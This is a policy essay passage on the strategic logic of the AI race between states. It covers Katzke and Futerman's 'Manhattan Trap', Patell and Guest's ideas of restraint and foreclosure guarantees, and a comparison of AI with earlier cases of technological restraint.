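*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a state's race to superintelligence defeats itself. The race is attractive if superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, but that prospect gives rivals a strong reason to stop that state by force before it succeeds. Haste also makes the state more likely to lose control of the system, and success could concentrate enough power at home to threaten democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in something closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

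A defender of racing could reply that rivals might not recognise the moment to attack, or might not dare to attack a nuclear power. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ greatly over how likely such a war is. A stag hunt also requires trust, and the two governments have little trust in each other. But the argument still undermines the claim that winning the race would make a state safe, because a rival might attack before the race is won.

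Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would decide not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if AI made this easy. It would give up only this use of AI and could continue to develop the technology. The concession would serve American interests, because even a war that the country was likely to win would be extremely damaging. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

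The United States might not need to convince an adversary completely that it would respect the adversary's independence. Suppose that the adversary sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the adversary's independence. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the adversary loses its independence. If the adversary would go to war over any chance above 10%, the United States only has to lower the last estimate from 40% to below a third.

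Promises of this kind are still hard to believe, and Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, a penalty that would deter a government today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Second, a well-meaning government may have an aggressive successor or become more aggressive as its power grows. Both problems seriously weaken public promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it.

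Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries' independence. Like the destruction of warheads after 1991, these steps remove an option instead of relying on a promise not to use it. Some of their proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist. A government would also have to consider its companies, because foreign observers may not distinguish them from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American power.

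Restraint in use would do nothing about accidents, and it would not stop companies and governments from racing. But it does show that developing powerful AI and choosing how to use it are separate decisions, which race logic treats as one. A state that continues its own work because it fears a rival will get powerful AI first can still give up the most threatening thing it could do with the result.

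### AI compared with three earlier cases

| Condition | Biological weapons, 1969 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | CFCs, 1988 | AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Small for a nuclear power | Scientific credit, with little commerce yet | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Nearly the whole business of some companies, and possibly military dominance |
| Substitute | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Weakened bacteria within months | More expensive chemicals, years away for the main uses | Existing models, for a short time |
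| Cost of resuming | Two to three years to reopen the plant | Low | Of little importance with a ban in prospect | Low after weeks, high once rivals have moved ahead |
| Who bore the harm | Mostly people elsewhere | Laboratory staff first | The public, hardly the firm | The public, and in a catastrophe the builder too |
| Private cost of going on | Protest at home | Infection, liability and outside control | Tighter regulation and a damaged reputation | Lawsuits, security failures and public distrust |
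| Could rivals fill the gap? | Yes, and the Soviet programme grew | Hardly, since the leading laboratories had stopped | Yes, until the treaty took effect | Yes for sales, only partly for frontier progress |
| Would rivals match it? | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and broke it | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, with a treaty | For cheap steps, but not yet for delays in training |
| Could outsiders check? | Poorly | Through publications | Fairly well | Releases yes, training hardly |

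AI most resembles recombinant DNA research when a company is considering a halt of a few weeks. The work is easy to resume, a few laboratories lead the field, and researchers have reason to fear an accident. The resemblance weakens as the halt gets longer, because the biologists of 1974 had no trillion-dollar companies to protect and their rivals had stopped too.

Nixon renounced biological weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless, so his decision is a poor guide for a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power. It is a better guide for one that trusts its nuclear deterrent. DuPont came to favour limits on CFCs, which its own industry produced, but it had a substitute to sell once they took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI would have only the same product, developed more slowly, so they have more reason than DuPont did to make sure that any limit also applies to their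 competitors.
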